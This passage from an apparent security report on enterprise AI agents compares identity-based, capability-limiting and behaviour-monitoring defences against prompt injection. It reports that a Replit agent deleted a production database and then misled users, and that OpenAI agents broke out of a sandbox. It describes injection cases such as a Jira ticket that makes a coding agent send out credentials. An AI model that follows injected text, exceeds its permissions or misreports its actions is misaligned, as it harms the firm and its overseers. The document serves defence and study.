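| Spoofing | A thief uses an agent's key, or an outside program poses as an agent | A separate key for each agent; proof of identity from both sides of every connection |
| Tampering | An outsider plants text in a mailbox, a file or an agent's memory | Limits on who can write; checks before anything enters memory |
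| Repudiation | The log names an employee who did not choose the action | Tokens that name both the employee and the agent |
| Information disclosure | An agent finds a salary file and emails it to a stranger | Narrow read access; a list of approved recipients |
| Denial of service | Agents answer one another's messages in a loop until the mail system slows down | Rate limits |
| Elevation of privilege | The author of an email gains the use of the agent's access | Least privilege; a new permission check for every request |

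The old checklist still works well. Every heading covers a plausible threat, and security teams already know how to operate a control for each one. The controls against tampering are the weakest, because a company cannot stop strangers from writing to a mailbox that exists to receive their mail.

Two catalogues add detail that STRIDE lacks. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, released one for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of its ten entries to real incidents or published exploits. Five entries make existing STRIDE headings more specific: abuse of identity and privilege, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, and insecure messages between agents.

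The other five fit STRIDE less well. In goal hijack, as in EchoLeak, the agent keeps its account but its purpose changes. In tool misuse, an agent can do harm through a series of calls that are each permitted. Cascading failures can begin with a mistake, as when a security agent misreads harmless traffic as an attack and prompts other agents to shut systems down. In human–agent trust exploitation, an agent's confident but wrong explanation persuades an employee to approve something harmful. A rogue agent departs from its purpose, like the one on the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Teams that use STRIDE ask what an attacker could do, so they could easily miss failures that involve no attacker.

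MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, run by the US research organisation MITRE. Several of its entries change how the firm should read its own diagram:

- MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers data that leaves inside a seemingly legitimate action. The action may be an email, but it may also be an edit to a shared document or an update to a customer record, so the messaging tool may not be the only way out.
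- MITRE's *Data from AI Services* notes that companies may connect agents to sources their users cannot open directly. Someone who can only chat with such an agent may still get at those sources through it.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* concerns passwords and keys in document stores, code repositories and mail. The Drift thieves searched stolen support cases for the same things.
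- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, an entry contributed by researchers at Zenity, which sells security products for agents, covers hostile content that an attacker leaves where an agent will find it.

The firm should also record which entries do not apply. Its agents cannot run code or delete files, so it can set aside OWASP's entry on code execution and MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. If a team later gives its agents a tool that edits files, the firm must reopen the MITRE entry.

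MITRE keeps adding to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project with industry, and a move to monthly releases. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), MITRE has also begun adding AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, its older and more widely used catalogue of attacks on company networks, and the October version includes them. Security teams are therefore extending the existing model in practice, but a firm that checked its agents against ATLAS in spring will have new techniques to check by winter.

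### What an agent can reach in combination

An ordinary access review checks one account and one permission at a time, so every agent at the firm would pass. Reviewers have to consider each agent's three abilities together to catch the danger.

It also has to consider agents together. Suppose the firm lets one agent read salary files but send messages only inside the company, and lets another write to outsiders but read no salary files. Each would pass a review on its own. But if the first agent can email the second, an attacker who misleads both can get salary data out of the company. With 1,000 agents that can all write to one another, there are 499,500 pairs, too many to review by hand.

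The firm can make this manageable by sorting agents into roles and setting rules between the roles. For example, an agent that reads mail from outside might be unable to message one that reads salaries. The agencies recommend similar roles, separating agents that read, agents that act and agents that coordinate. The firm should also search its own files for passwords before the agents do, since an agent that finds a password can get into whatever that password opens.

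### Impersonation and delegation

An agent usually works for someone, and impersonation is one of the two main ways companies give it that person's access. The agent uses the employee's own token or login session. South notes that services therefore often log the agent's calls as the employee's own actions.

In delegation, the agent acts on the employee's behalf while remaining visible as itself. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise some supplier contracts:

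1. The employee logs in, and the company's identity provider issues a token in the employee's name.
2. The agent proves its own identity with its own key.
3. The agent presents both to an authorisation server and asks to read the contracts folder.
4. The server checks the company's policy and issues a new token for that purpose.
5. The file store checks the new token, returns the contracts and logs both identities.

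The new token is a short signed record. The field "sub", for subject, names the employee whose authority the agent is using, and the field "act", for actor, names the agent. Other fields can specify which service may accept the token, which actions it permits and when it expires. Here, they might limit the token to reading the contracts folder in the file store for ten minutes. If the agent tries to open the salary folder, the file store denies access, even though the employee could have opened it.

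Agents do some tasks, such as compiling a nightly report, that aren't on behalf of any employee. An agent needs its own permissions for these tasks. South points out that one agent may switch between acting for an employee and acting on its own. The log should record which it was doing.

An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent. The rule here is that authority can only shrink. If the employee may perform the set of actions A₀, the first agent receives A₁ and its helper receives A₂, then every action in A₂ must also be in A₁, and every action in A₁ must be in A₀:

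A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

The employee in the example can read thousands of files and write to anyone. The first agent can read the contracts folder and reply to the employee. A helper that extracts dates from three contracts can read those three files but cannot send anything.

Engineers can enforce the rule in two ways. With token exchange, an agent goes back to the authorisation server for a narrower token each time it delegates. This keeps control in one place and makes access easier to withdraw, but adds some delay. With capability tokens, such as macaroons and biscuits, an agent can add restrictions to a token itself, and nobody further down the chain can remove them. Capability tokens suit loosely connected agents, but South considers revoking them a largely unsolved problem, because a user who cuts off the first agent can't immediately revoke the tokens it has already passed on.

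In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) measured the effect of narrowing agents' permissions. They built a small authorisation broker, a program that checks every tool call against the agent's token, and compared it with a common arrangement in which all agents share one broad credential. In 2,000 randomised scenarios, an attacker took over a helper agent in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions. The helper could perform all of them with the shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

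Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they ran the test without a live model. The figure of 1.5 also mostly reflects the set-up, since it is the average size of the task the helper received. A real company would have to describe each task just as precisely, but office tasks are often as vague as "Sort out the Henderson account." The more important finding is that a compromised helper's reach depended on its task and not on the size of the company.

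The same researchers examined how much of this protection existing frameworks and standards provide. They set eight requirements, including narrowing at each hop, tokens that only their rightful holder can use, and quick revocation. Three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of them by default, and MCP's authorisation rules partly met some. None of the nine identity standards they reviewed covered all eight. They also cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers exposed their tools without authentication.

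Tokens bound to their holder deserve more attention than they get. An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy, as the Drift thefts showed, but a bound token works only with a private key that stays with the agent. If Drift's tokens had been bound, the thieves would have needed to steal the keys as well.

The example firm is an easy case because its agents, files and login system all belong to one company. The problem is harder when one of its agents hands work to a supplier's agent, which hands part of it to a third company. Otsuka and colleagues find that no deployed protocol can prove, at the third or fourth handoff, which person authorised which agent to take which action.

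### Identity and intention

All of these checks establish who is acting and what they may do. Otsuka and colleagues argue that they miss the main danger, because an attacker can take control of an agent in the middle of a task without changing its credentials. The token's signature is still valid and the model is still the registered one, so the agent passes every check while following the attacker's instructions. The agencies want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code, but a hijacked agent would pass that test too, because the injected text changes only the model's input.

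EchoLeak is an example, because a token naming both Copilot and the employee would have been correct in every field. The same is true of the agencies' procurement scenario, where the attacker works through a trusted agent and the logs therefore look legitimate. Narrow delegation helps only when the attacker wants something outside the task. If an employee asks an agent to summarise an email thread and reply to everyone on it, the agent must be able to read the thread and write to those people, and an attacker among them may need no other access.

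Companies already live with the same gap in human accounts, since a payroll clerk's valid login doesn't prove good intentions either. But reading an email rarely turns a clerk against the company, as prompt injection can do to an agent. The clerk can also explain an action afterwards and lose their job over it, which deters some theft. Giving an agent an identity adds no such deterrence, although holding its owner responsible may add some.

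The agencies and South claim that identity makes other things possible, not that it proves intention, so the objection is not fatal to their view. They recommend filters, monitoring and human approval alongside identity.

When an agent uses an employee's login, the firm cannot restrict the agent without also restricting the employee. Once the agent has its own identity, the firm can give it access to only the contracts folder, for example, provided that something other than the model enforces the limit.

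Separate identities also improve attribution. The firm can keep its alarm for employees who open 200 files in an hour and set a different threshold for agents, which is impossible while both appear under one name. Investigators can see which agent opened a file, but to learn why, they have to examine that agent's context, which they can do only if the firm has logged enough of it.

The benefit is clearest when a firm has to revoke access. If one agent starts behaving strangely, the firm can cut it off without interrupting its owner or the other 999 agents. If forty agents share a key, the firm has to stop all forty or leave the suspect one running, and people under pressure tend to put off stopping all forty. South adds that after a compromise, the company should cancel the agent's current credentials and also delete its identity from every connected service, since forgotten permissions can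 let an attacker back in.

Revocation may still come too late, so South suggests credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations. A token that allows 20 reads stops the agent after 20, however fast it works. A token that expires after ten minutes doesn't limit the number of reads. At the example firm, an agent usually reads about seven documents in that time, but a hijacked agent can read much faster.

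Strict identity rules can backfire. Otsuka and colleagues warn that when a company blocks unregistered agents, employees who depend on them may move to services the company cannot see. Quick registration would reduce that temptation, but it would also leave a busy security team less time to examine what each agent can access.

The agencies do not treat good account management as sufficient. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. The example firm could register all 1,000 agents, assign each an owner and replace every shared key, and still go against this advice by letting the agents read strangers' mail, search the internal files and send messages.

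## Second view: assume agents will be misled and limit their powers

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) concedes that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. Some security researchers therefore begin their threat model by assuming that an attacker's text has already misled the agent. They ask what the agent could do next and remove its ability to take any unacceptable action.

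Engineers already design operating systems to treat programs as untrusted and check each request to open a file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes the same arrangement for agents. The model may request any action, but a separate program called a reference monitor checks each request and refuses those that a policy forbids.

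### Why the flaw may be permanent

A leading statement of this view is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, largely because developers learned to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately.

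David C argues that nothing in the way a language model works separates instructions from data, since it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make prompt injection less likely or less harmful. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

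The practical advice is to assume the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the firm's files, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

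This argument rests on how models work and is not a proof. David C says only that the flaw may never go away. Models resist most attempts. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. But no model resisted every attack, and emails cost little to send. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who sends a thousand malicious emails can expect about five to work.

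Limits would also still be useful with a much better model. A rule that stops an agent from sending payroll data outside the company works whether a stranger misled the agent, the agent made a mistake, or it was pursuing a goal of its own, as OpenAI's agents were at Hugging Face. The main weakness of this view is that limits are software too, and a capable agent may attack them, as those agents did when they broke out of their sandbox.

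### Breaking up the dangerous combination

The simplest limit is never to give one agent all three of the abilities that made EchoLeak possible. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names this combination and observes that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which injected instructions could send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, meaning one agent task from the request that began it to its last tool call, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

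- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, so it also covers an agent that could delete a database. If a task needs all three, the agent must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta also allows a one-way switch, in which an agent browses the web first and loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal data.

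Every agent at the example firm breaks this rule. The firm can remove any of the three abilities, with different results.

| Ability removed | What a misled agent could still do | Work the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from strangers | Follow text in a saved invoice, a known contact's hijacked mailbox or its own memory, then search the files and send them out | Answering new customers |
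| Searching internal files | Leak the emails it has read, send fraudulent messages from a company address, or ask another agent to search | Any reply that depends on company records |
| Sending messages | Search widely, give its employee a false summary, or save an attacker's instructions in memory for a later task | Sending replies without a person |

Blocking the agent's outgoing messages protects best against data theft. Blocking mail from strangers still leaves several other ways for outsiders' text to reach the agent. Meta expects an agent without access to sensitive data or systems to do no meaningful harm. That seems too optimistic for an office, where such an agent could still send a fraudulent payment request, which is more convincing when it comes from a real company address. Memory also weakens a rule that applies per session, because text from one session can affect the next,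 so the firm would have to treat memory as untrusted input.

Preventing an agent from leaking data is hard because so many tools can transmit data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown sites but let a basic network-testing command run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent put a secret key in the address it was testing. Looking up that address sent the key to the attacker's server.

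OpenAI offers this kind of limit as an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, which it says most users don't need. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting disables tools that could carry data out and restricts web browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison (2026) welcomed the feature when OpenAI released it to personal and small-business accounts in June.

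### Banning combinations during a task

An agent that loses an ability for good also loses it for harmless tasks. Muruaga's alternative is to let an agent keep both abilities but stop it from combining them. A gateway between the agents and their tools holds a signed record of what each agent may do in the current session:

S = (R, A, D, X)

Here R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that must not both happen in one session. When an agent with scope S₁ hands work to a helper whose role has scope S₂, the gateway computes the helper's new scope:

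S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each hand-off can only remove permissions, as with delegated tokens, or add banned pairs. Suppose the firm bans the pair "read a confidential file" and "send a message outside". An agent may do either alone, but once it has read the payroll file, the gateway refuses every outside message for the rest of the session. A helper inherits this history, so passing the message to one doesn't get around the ban. The gateway can also ban longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it into another document and then sending it to a colleague.

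Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test program inserted the call the attacker wanted, so the test did not depend on whether the attack fooled the model. Across 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the gateway reduced the success rate of data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of theft. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as false calendar entries.

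Muruaga measured how much usefulness was lost on 949 pairings with a live model. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. For the office tasks, which are closest to the example firm's, completion fell from 96.2% to 81.5% without approvals and to 86.7% with them.

The zero success rate for theft depends on a complete list of banned pairs. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts at theft, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the benchmark's "direct harm" attacks got through, because each consisted of a single action that the agent was allowed to take. Theft also worked when the agent read the data in one session and sent it in the next. This is a realistic danger at the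 firm, where agents keep notes between tasks.

Companies can lift a ban on combining two actions when the declared task needs both. If an employee asks an agent to send a contract to a supplier, the agent must read a confidential file and write to an outsider, so the ban most relevant to theft would not apply. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and Muruaga designed the attacks meant to defeat the gateway.

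### Keeping credentials away from the agent

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) focuses on agents that make changes, and on what can go wrong between approval and action. An agent approved to take a test server out of service might substitute the name of a production server. Two tasks might use the same approval at once. Or the confirmation might get lost, so the agent tries again and makes the change twice.

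Their design takes the credentials away from the agent and checks each change separately:

1. The agent proposes an exact change. It has no password or key for the system it wants to change.
2. A controller checks the proposal against company policy and against evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word.
3. If the proposal passes, the controller signs a grant for that action, on that target, with those details.
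4. A gateway compares the agent's request with the grant, marks the grant as used, and only then obtains a credential for the target.
5. The target makes the change if the stated conditions still hold, for example that nobody has altered the server since the controller checked it.

At the example firm, a grant might allow one payment of a fixed amount to a particular supplier. A misled agent could not change the account number after the grant was issued or pay twice.

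The implementation passed all 58 of its tests, one of which contained 12 attack scenarios. He and Yu also made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 single-use allowances, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance. These tests covered only the mechanism, with no language model, on one computer and against a simulated target. He and Yu did not measure how much useful work an agent could still do. In one scenario, they deliberately wrote a permissive policy that approved a harmful change, and the gateway carried out the change exactly as approved.

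This design suits payments, deletions and changes to access rights, which are fairly rare and easy to describe exactly. It would be cumbersome for a million document reads a day. It also helps only if every route to the protected system passes through the gateway, and the gateway itself attracts attackers because it can obtain the credentials they would previously have stolen from the agent.

### Tracking which data may influence an action

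A finer kind of limit depends on where each piece of information came from. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced an influential version called CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it as a development of Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and send the total to Julie in accounts:

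1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the invoice, writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and messages Julie.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the invoice where the planning model cannot read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks where each value came from and whether the policy lets it go to Julie.

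Text hidden in the invoice can't add a recipient or another search, because the program is written before any model reads the invoice. The hidden text can still make the second model report the wrong total, and Julie might then pay too much.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. FIDES labels data by how secret it is and whether its source is trusted. Anything made from several inputs takes the most restrictive of their labels, so one email from a stranger makes the agent's whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks risky tools. To avoid this, FIDES keeps the email out of the context and lets the agent refer to it by a name. If the agent needs information from the email to choose its next step, a separate model without tools can read it and return a restricted answer, such as yes or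 no.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. An ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. With the policy checks on, the benchmark recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues examined them and judged that none was real. The share of tasks completed without an attack shows what the protection cost:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
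|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Policy checks alone made the agent nearly useless on Slack tasks, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. Many banking and Slack tasks are hard to plan in advance because the agent must read something before it can know what to do. The result of zero successful attacks also somewhat overstates the protection, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. The firm would have to label its own files, and could easily mark a saved invoice as internal and therefore trusted.

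CaMeL showed a similar loss of usefulness in later tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version through AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of harmless tasks. Both teams were promoting rival systems, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL well. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their own extension of CaMeL tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest ones.

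They built the extension because CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, then instructed a notification agent to send Julie a summary. All three used CaMeL, but the coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the notification agent, which treated the whole text as a trusted request. An instruction planted in the database therefore made the notification agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

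The extension sends instructions and data through separate channels. On a benchmark of cooperating agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extension. The improvement over CaMeL alone is small on this benchmark, but a defense shown to work among cooperating agents matters to a firm whose 1,000 agents can all write to one another.

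Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are an even harder case, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the previous one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made the planner write out every branch of its plan before anything appeared on screen. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without this restriction, the restricted agent succeeded in 28% on the first attempt and 57% when given five attempts. An attacker could not add steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could steer the agent down an existing branch to a malicious site.

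Labels also accumulate. If an agent keeps the "secret" label in its memory after reading one payroll file, everything it produces later is labelled secret too, and the policy blocks more and more of its work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents connected in different ways. Direct links between agents reduced it, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents, but none of the simulated arrangements prevented it. Companies therefore need a way to declare some results safe to release, such as a headcount taken from the payroll file, but attackers can then target the person or system that makes that decision.

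### Useful agents and permitted thefts

Limiting an office assistant's powers can remove what makes it useful, which is that it can read a customer's email, look up the account and reply. *The Same Zero* (2026) compared several defences in banking tests, including a filter that removes tools the task doesn't seem to need. No attack succeeded with the filter, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, down from 86.6% with no defence. Many managers would refuse that trade, because only 4.3% of attacks had succeeded against the undefended agent.

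Newer systems are designed to restrict agents less. *ATrust* (2026) argues that fixed trust boundaries withhold outside information that a task needs, and proposes boundaries that adapt to the task. Attacks succeeded between 0.18% and 4.48% of the time across ten test settings, and in eight of them the agent completed more of its tasks than an undefended one. With *Kairos*, usefulness on harmless tasks was 51.7% in one test, close to the 53.3% without the defence. But on open-ended tasks under attack, it was 37.1%, compared with 55.5% without the defence. Injections tailored to Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

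A more troublesome objection is that a theft can stay within the limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a company permits email, a misled agent can send sensitive data in a plausible message. For example, a supplier might email an agent that answers suppliers' questions about their contracts, and hide a request for a competitor's prices in the message. The agent is allowed to read contracts and write to suppliers, and a ban on combining the two would make its job impossible. A single-use grant for the reply would help only if the controller noticed the prices in it. Labels could stop the theft if the firm had recorded who may see each contract and the agent's work didn't require many exceptions.

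Neither objection defeats the case for limits, because David C and Muruaga promise only that limits will contain the damage, not that they will prevent every theft. If the agent in the example can open only the contracts of the supplier it is answering, it can't reveal a competitor's prices. The firm can't restrict every agent that tightly, since some tasks need broad access, but most of its agents probably don't need all the access they have.

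Limits also make monitoring easier. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. An agent without limits produces few refusals. A refusal gives analysts something to investigate, though it doesn't prove an attack, since strict limits also block plenty of harmless actions.

The firm also has less to watch. Suppose only 50 of its 1,000 agents need to read strangers' mail, search files and send messages in the same session, and those 50 read 50,000 documents a day. The hypothetical detector from the first section, with its false-positive rate of 0.1%, would raise about 50 false alerts a day for these agents, compared with 1,000 across the whole firm. If all 100 hostile reads fell on those agents and the detector still caught 90, nearly two in three alerts would be real, up from one in twelve. It might well catch fewer,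 because a thief who keeps to permitted actions looks more like an ordinary user. The other 950 agents could still send fraudulent messages or mislead employees, but an outsider could no longer steal the firm's files using any one of them alone.

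## Third view: judge agents by their behaviour over a session

An attacker who uses only permitted actions can get past both identity checks and limits. Some security teams and vendors therefore argue that nobody can judge an authorised action on its own. They compare each action with the agent's assigned task and the steps before and after it.

Suppose an agent on an engineer's laptop reads the engineer's SSH keys, secret files that let a program log in to other machines. If the engineer asked it to replace old keys, the read is part of the job. If the engineer asked it to summarise a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking program, the read is alarming, especially if the agent then contacts an outside website. The agent, credentials, permission and file are the same in both cases, so a rule about the file alone has to allow both reads or block both. A monitor can tell them apart only by looking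 at the request and the surrounding steps.

The ticket example comes from *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detection system at Uber. *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise* (Willbanks, 2026) gives a slower example. A developer's assistant that normally summarises source code begins to open repositories it has never used, call new services and send messages out. No single step is clearly malicious. Willbanks is a marketing manager at Exabeam, which sells software that looks for such changes and so profits if customers accept the argument.

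This kind of judgement is easier to make about agents than about employees in one respect. An agent's task is usually written down, often with some of the model's reasoning, whereas an investigator can rarely establish why an employee opened a file.

Uber's system uses this evidence to check whether the agent's actions serve the request. Exabeam compares the actions with past behaviour and, according to its *Agent Behavior Analytics*, doesn't try to infer intent. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between detectors that rely on signals extracted from a session and monitors that interpret the session in light of its goal.

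### How ADR examines a session

ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response) begins with a sensor on each employee's computer. Coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep local records of their work, and the sensor combines these into sessions. It collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, each MCP tool call with its arguments and result, and details of the installed tools and software packages.

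Li and colleagues built the sensor because ordinary endpoint monitoring records file, process and network activity but not the reasons for it. In the ticket case, it would record that the agent read the keys and made the web request, but not that the engineer had asked only for a summary.

This is a good reason to add the agent's own records, but not to stop monitoring files and processes. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded operating-system activity and agent transcripts for 4,047 sessions. Detectors could find attacks from the operating-system records alone, but generally did better with both. Each kind of evidence exposed attacks that were hard to see in the other. For example, a tampered tool can copy a credentials file while returning a normal answer, which leaves nothing odd in the transcript.

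The sensor runs once an hour, so ADR usually finds an attack after the damage is done. Uber's detector works in two stages. First, a language model screens every session for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests involving passwords or permissions, and risky combinations of ordinary steps. It closes the sessions that look clearly harmless and passes the rest to the second stage. In Uber's tests, the first stage settled 40.7% of tasks, taking an average of 2.3 seconds each.

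A second model investigates the remaining sessions and can consult three sources:

- Source code, to learn what a tool does regardless of its description.
- Threat intelligence, which lists known attack techniques and advice on recognising them.
- Company policy, to check whether an action breaks an internal rule.

The model chooses which of these to consult and takes 29.7 seconds on average. The whole process costs 2.4 cents per task. If the example firm's agents read 100 documents in a typical session, they would run 10,000 sessions a day, and checking every session would cost about $240 a day.

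Uber also simulated a fuller version of the ticket case, based on an attack published by researchers. An email automatically created a Jira ticket containing hidden instructions. When an engineer's coding agent read the ticket, the instructions made it read local configuration files and send out credentials. ADR flagged the injection, the access to credentials and the outgoing transfer.

To prepare the detector for attacks it hasn't met, a separate program called the Explorer generates variants of known ones and runs them in a sandbox. It scores each variant as follows:

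F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

Here ε is how far the attack got, σ is how harmless it looked, and τ is how much damage it could do. The exponent gives extra weight to damage. The Explorer modifies the highest-scoring variants again and adds useful discoveries to the threat intelligence.

### The benchmark

Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. The tasks drew on 133 MCP servers, covered 17 attack techniques and averaged 28.5 tool calls. ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks. Among three rival detectors, ALRPHFS caught 17 attacks and flagged 34 harmless tasks, GuardAgent caught 9 and flagged 30, and Meta's LlamaFirewall caught 8 and flagged 40.

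The comparison probably makes ADR look better than it is, because Uber's team chose the attacks, adapted the rivals' code, and organised ADR's threat intelligence around the same 17 techniques that the benchmark tests. Other researchers can still check the result, because Uber's *ADR* code repository includes the sensor, benchmark and detector, though not the Explorer.

The detection rate varied widely with the attacker's aim:

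| Attacker's aim | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | 13 of 19 |
| Permission abuse | 1 of 5 |
| Bypassing security controls | 5 of 5 |
| Manipulating reasoning or data | 5 of 9 |
| Disrupting operations | 4 of 4 |

The result for permission abuse is the most worrying. This category includes attacks that exploit an agent's excessive permissions, so the action is authorised and only its purpose is wrong. Judging behaviour over a session is supposed to be most useful in these cases. Five attacks are too few to establish a rate, since the 95% confidence interval for one success in five is about 0.5% to 72%. But the benchmark gives little reason to think ADR can recognise the misuse of valid permissions.

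Li and colleagues also removed one part of ADR at a time. They reported rates, and the counts below are the ones that fit them. The number of attacks varies slightly, presumably because a few runs failed.

| Version of ADR | Attacks caught | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| Without the quick first check | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| Without source code | 24 of 42 | 5 |
| Without threat intelligence | 24 of 41 | 2 |
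| Without company policy | 27 of 40 | 0 |

Uber designed the first check to let very few attacks through, yet the detector caught five more attacks without it. The check saved money and avoided two false alarms, but it closed some malicious sessions before the second model could investigate them. Source code helped the second model most, which suggests that knowing what a tool does matters as much as knowing what the user wanted. Company policy made almost no difference, and Li and colleagues think this is because most of the attacks broke obvious security principles. An office assistant that handles salaries and contracts might need the policies more, because whether it may send a document often depends on a company rule.

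### Zero errors in 260 harmless tasks

ADR's perfect score on harmless tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true false-positive rate is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks is:

(1 − p)^260

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.15%, so that is the 95% upper bound on the rate. At 10,000 sessions a day, this rate would mean about 115 false alarms daily. In slides for a later conference talk, also titled *ADR*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report more than 200,000 sessions a day at Uber. At that volume, the same rate would mean about 2,300 false alarms daily.

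The true rate could be far lower, but the benchmark is too small to show it. Uber would need about 3,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm to establish with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%. The tasks would also have to resemble its employees' real sessions, and GPT-4 wrote some of the benchmark's tasks. On AgentDojo, the public benchmark that Muruaga and others used to test limits, ADR caught all 38 attacks but flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks, or 5.5%.

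Attacks are also much rarer in practice than in the benchmark, where they made up 13.9% of tasks. Suppose 10 of the example firm's 10,000 daily sessions are attacks and ADR catches two-thirds of them. The firm's analysts would see about seven true alerts a day and between 0 and 115 false ones.

### Ten months at Uber

When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, ADR had run at Uber for more than ten months. It covered over 7,200 computers and processed over 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts reviewed the sessions it escalated and labelled 34% of these alerts true, 17% true but not malicious, and 49% false. Most of the true but non-malicious alerts came from Uber's own security testers, who imitate attacks. The false alerts came largely from sessions with a lot of material, such as an agent's analysis of a large codebase.

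The 49% is a share of alerts, not of harmless sessions, so it isn't a false-positive rate and doesn't contradict the benchmark. Li and colleagues don't give the number of alerts, so nobody outside Uber can work out the false-positive rate or the analysts' workload. They say many "false" alerts were cautious escalations of complex sessions rather than mistakes, but an analyst had to review those too. About half of the alerts were still correct, compared with one in twelve for the imaginary detector in the first section, but nobody knows how many attacks ADR missed.

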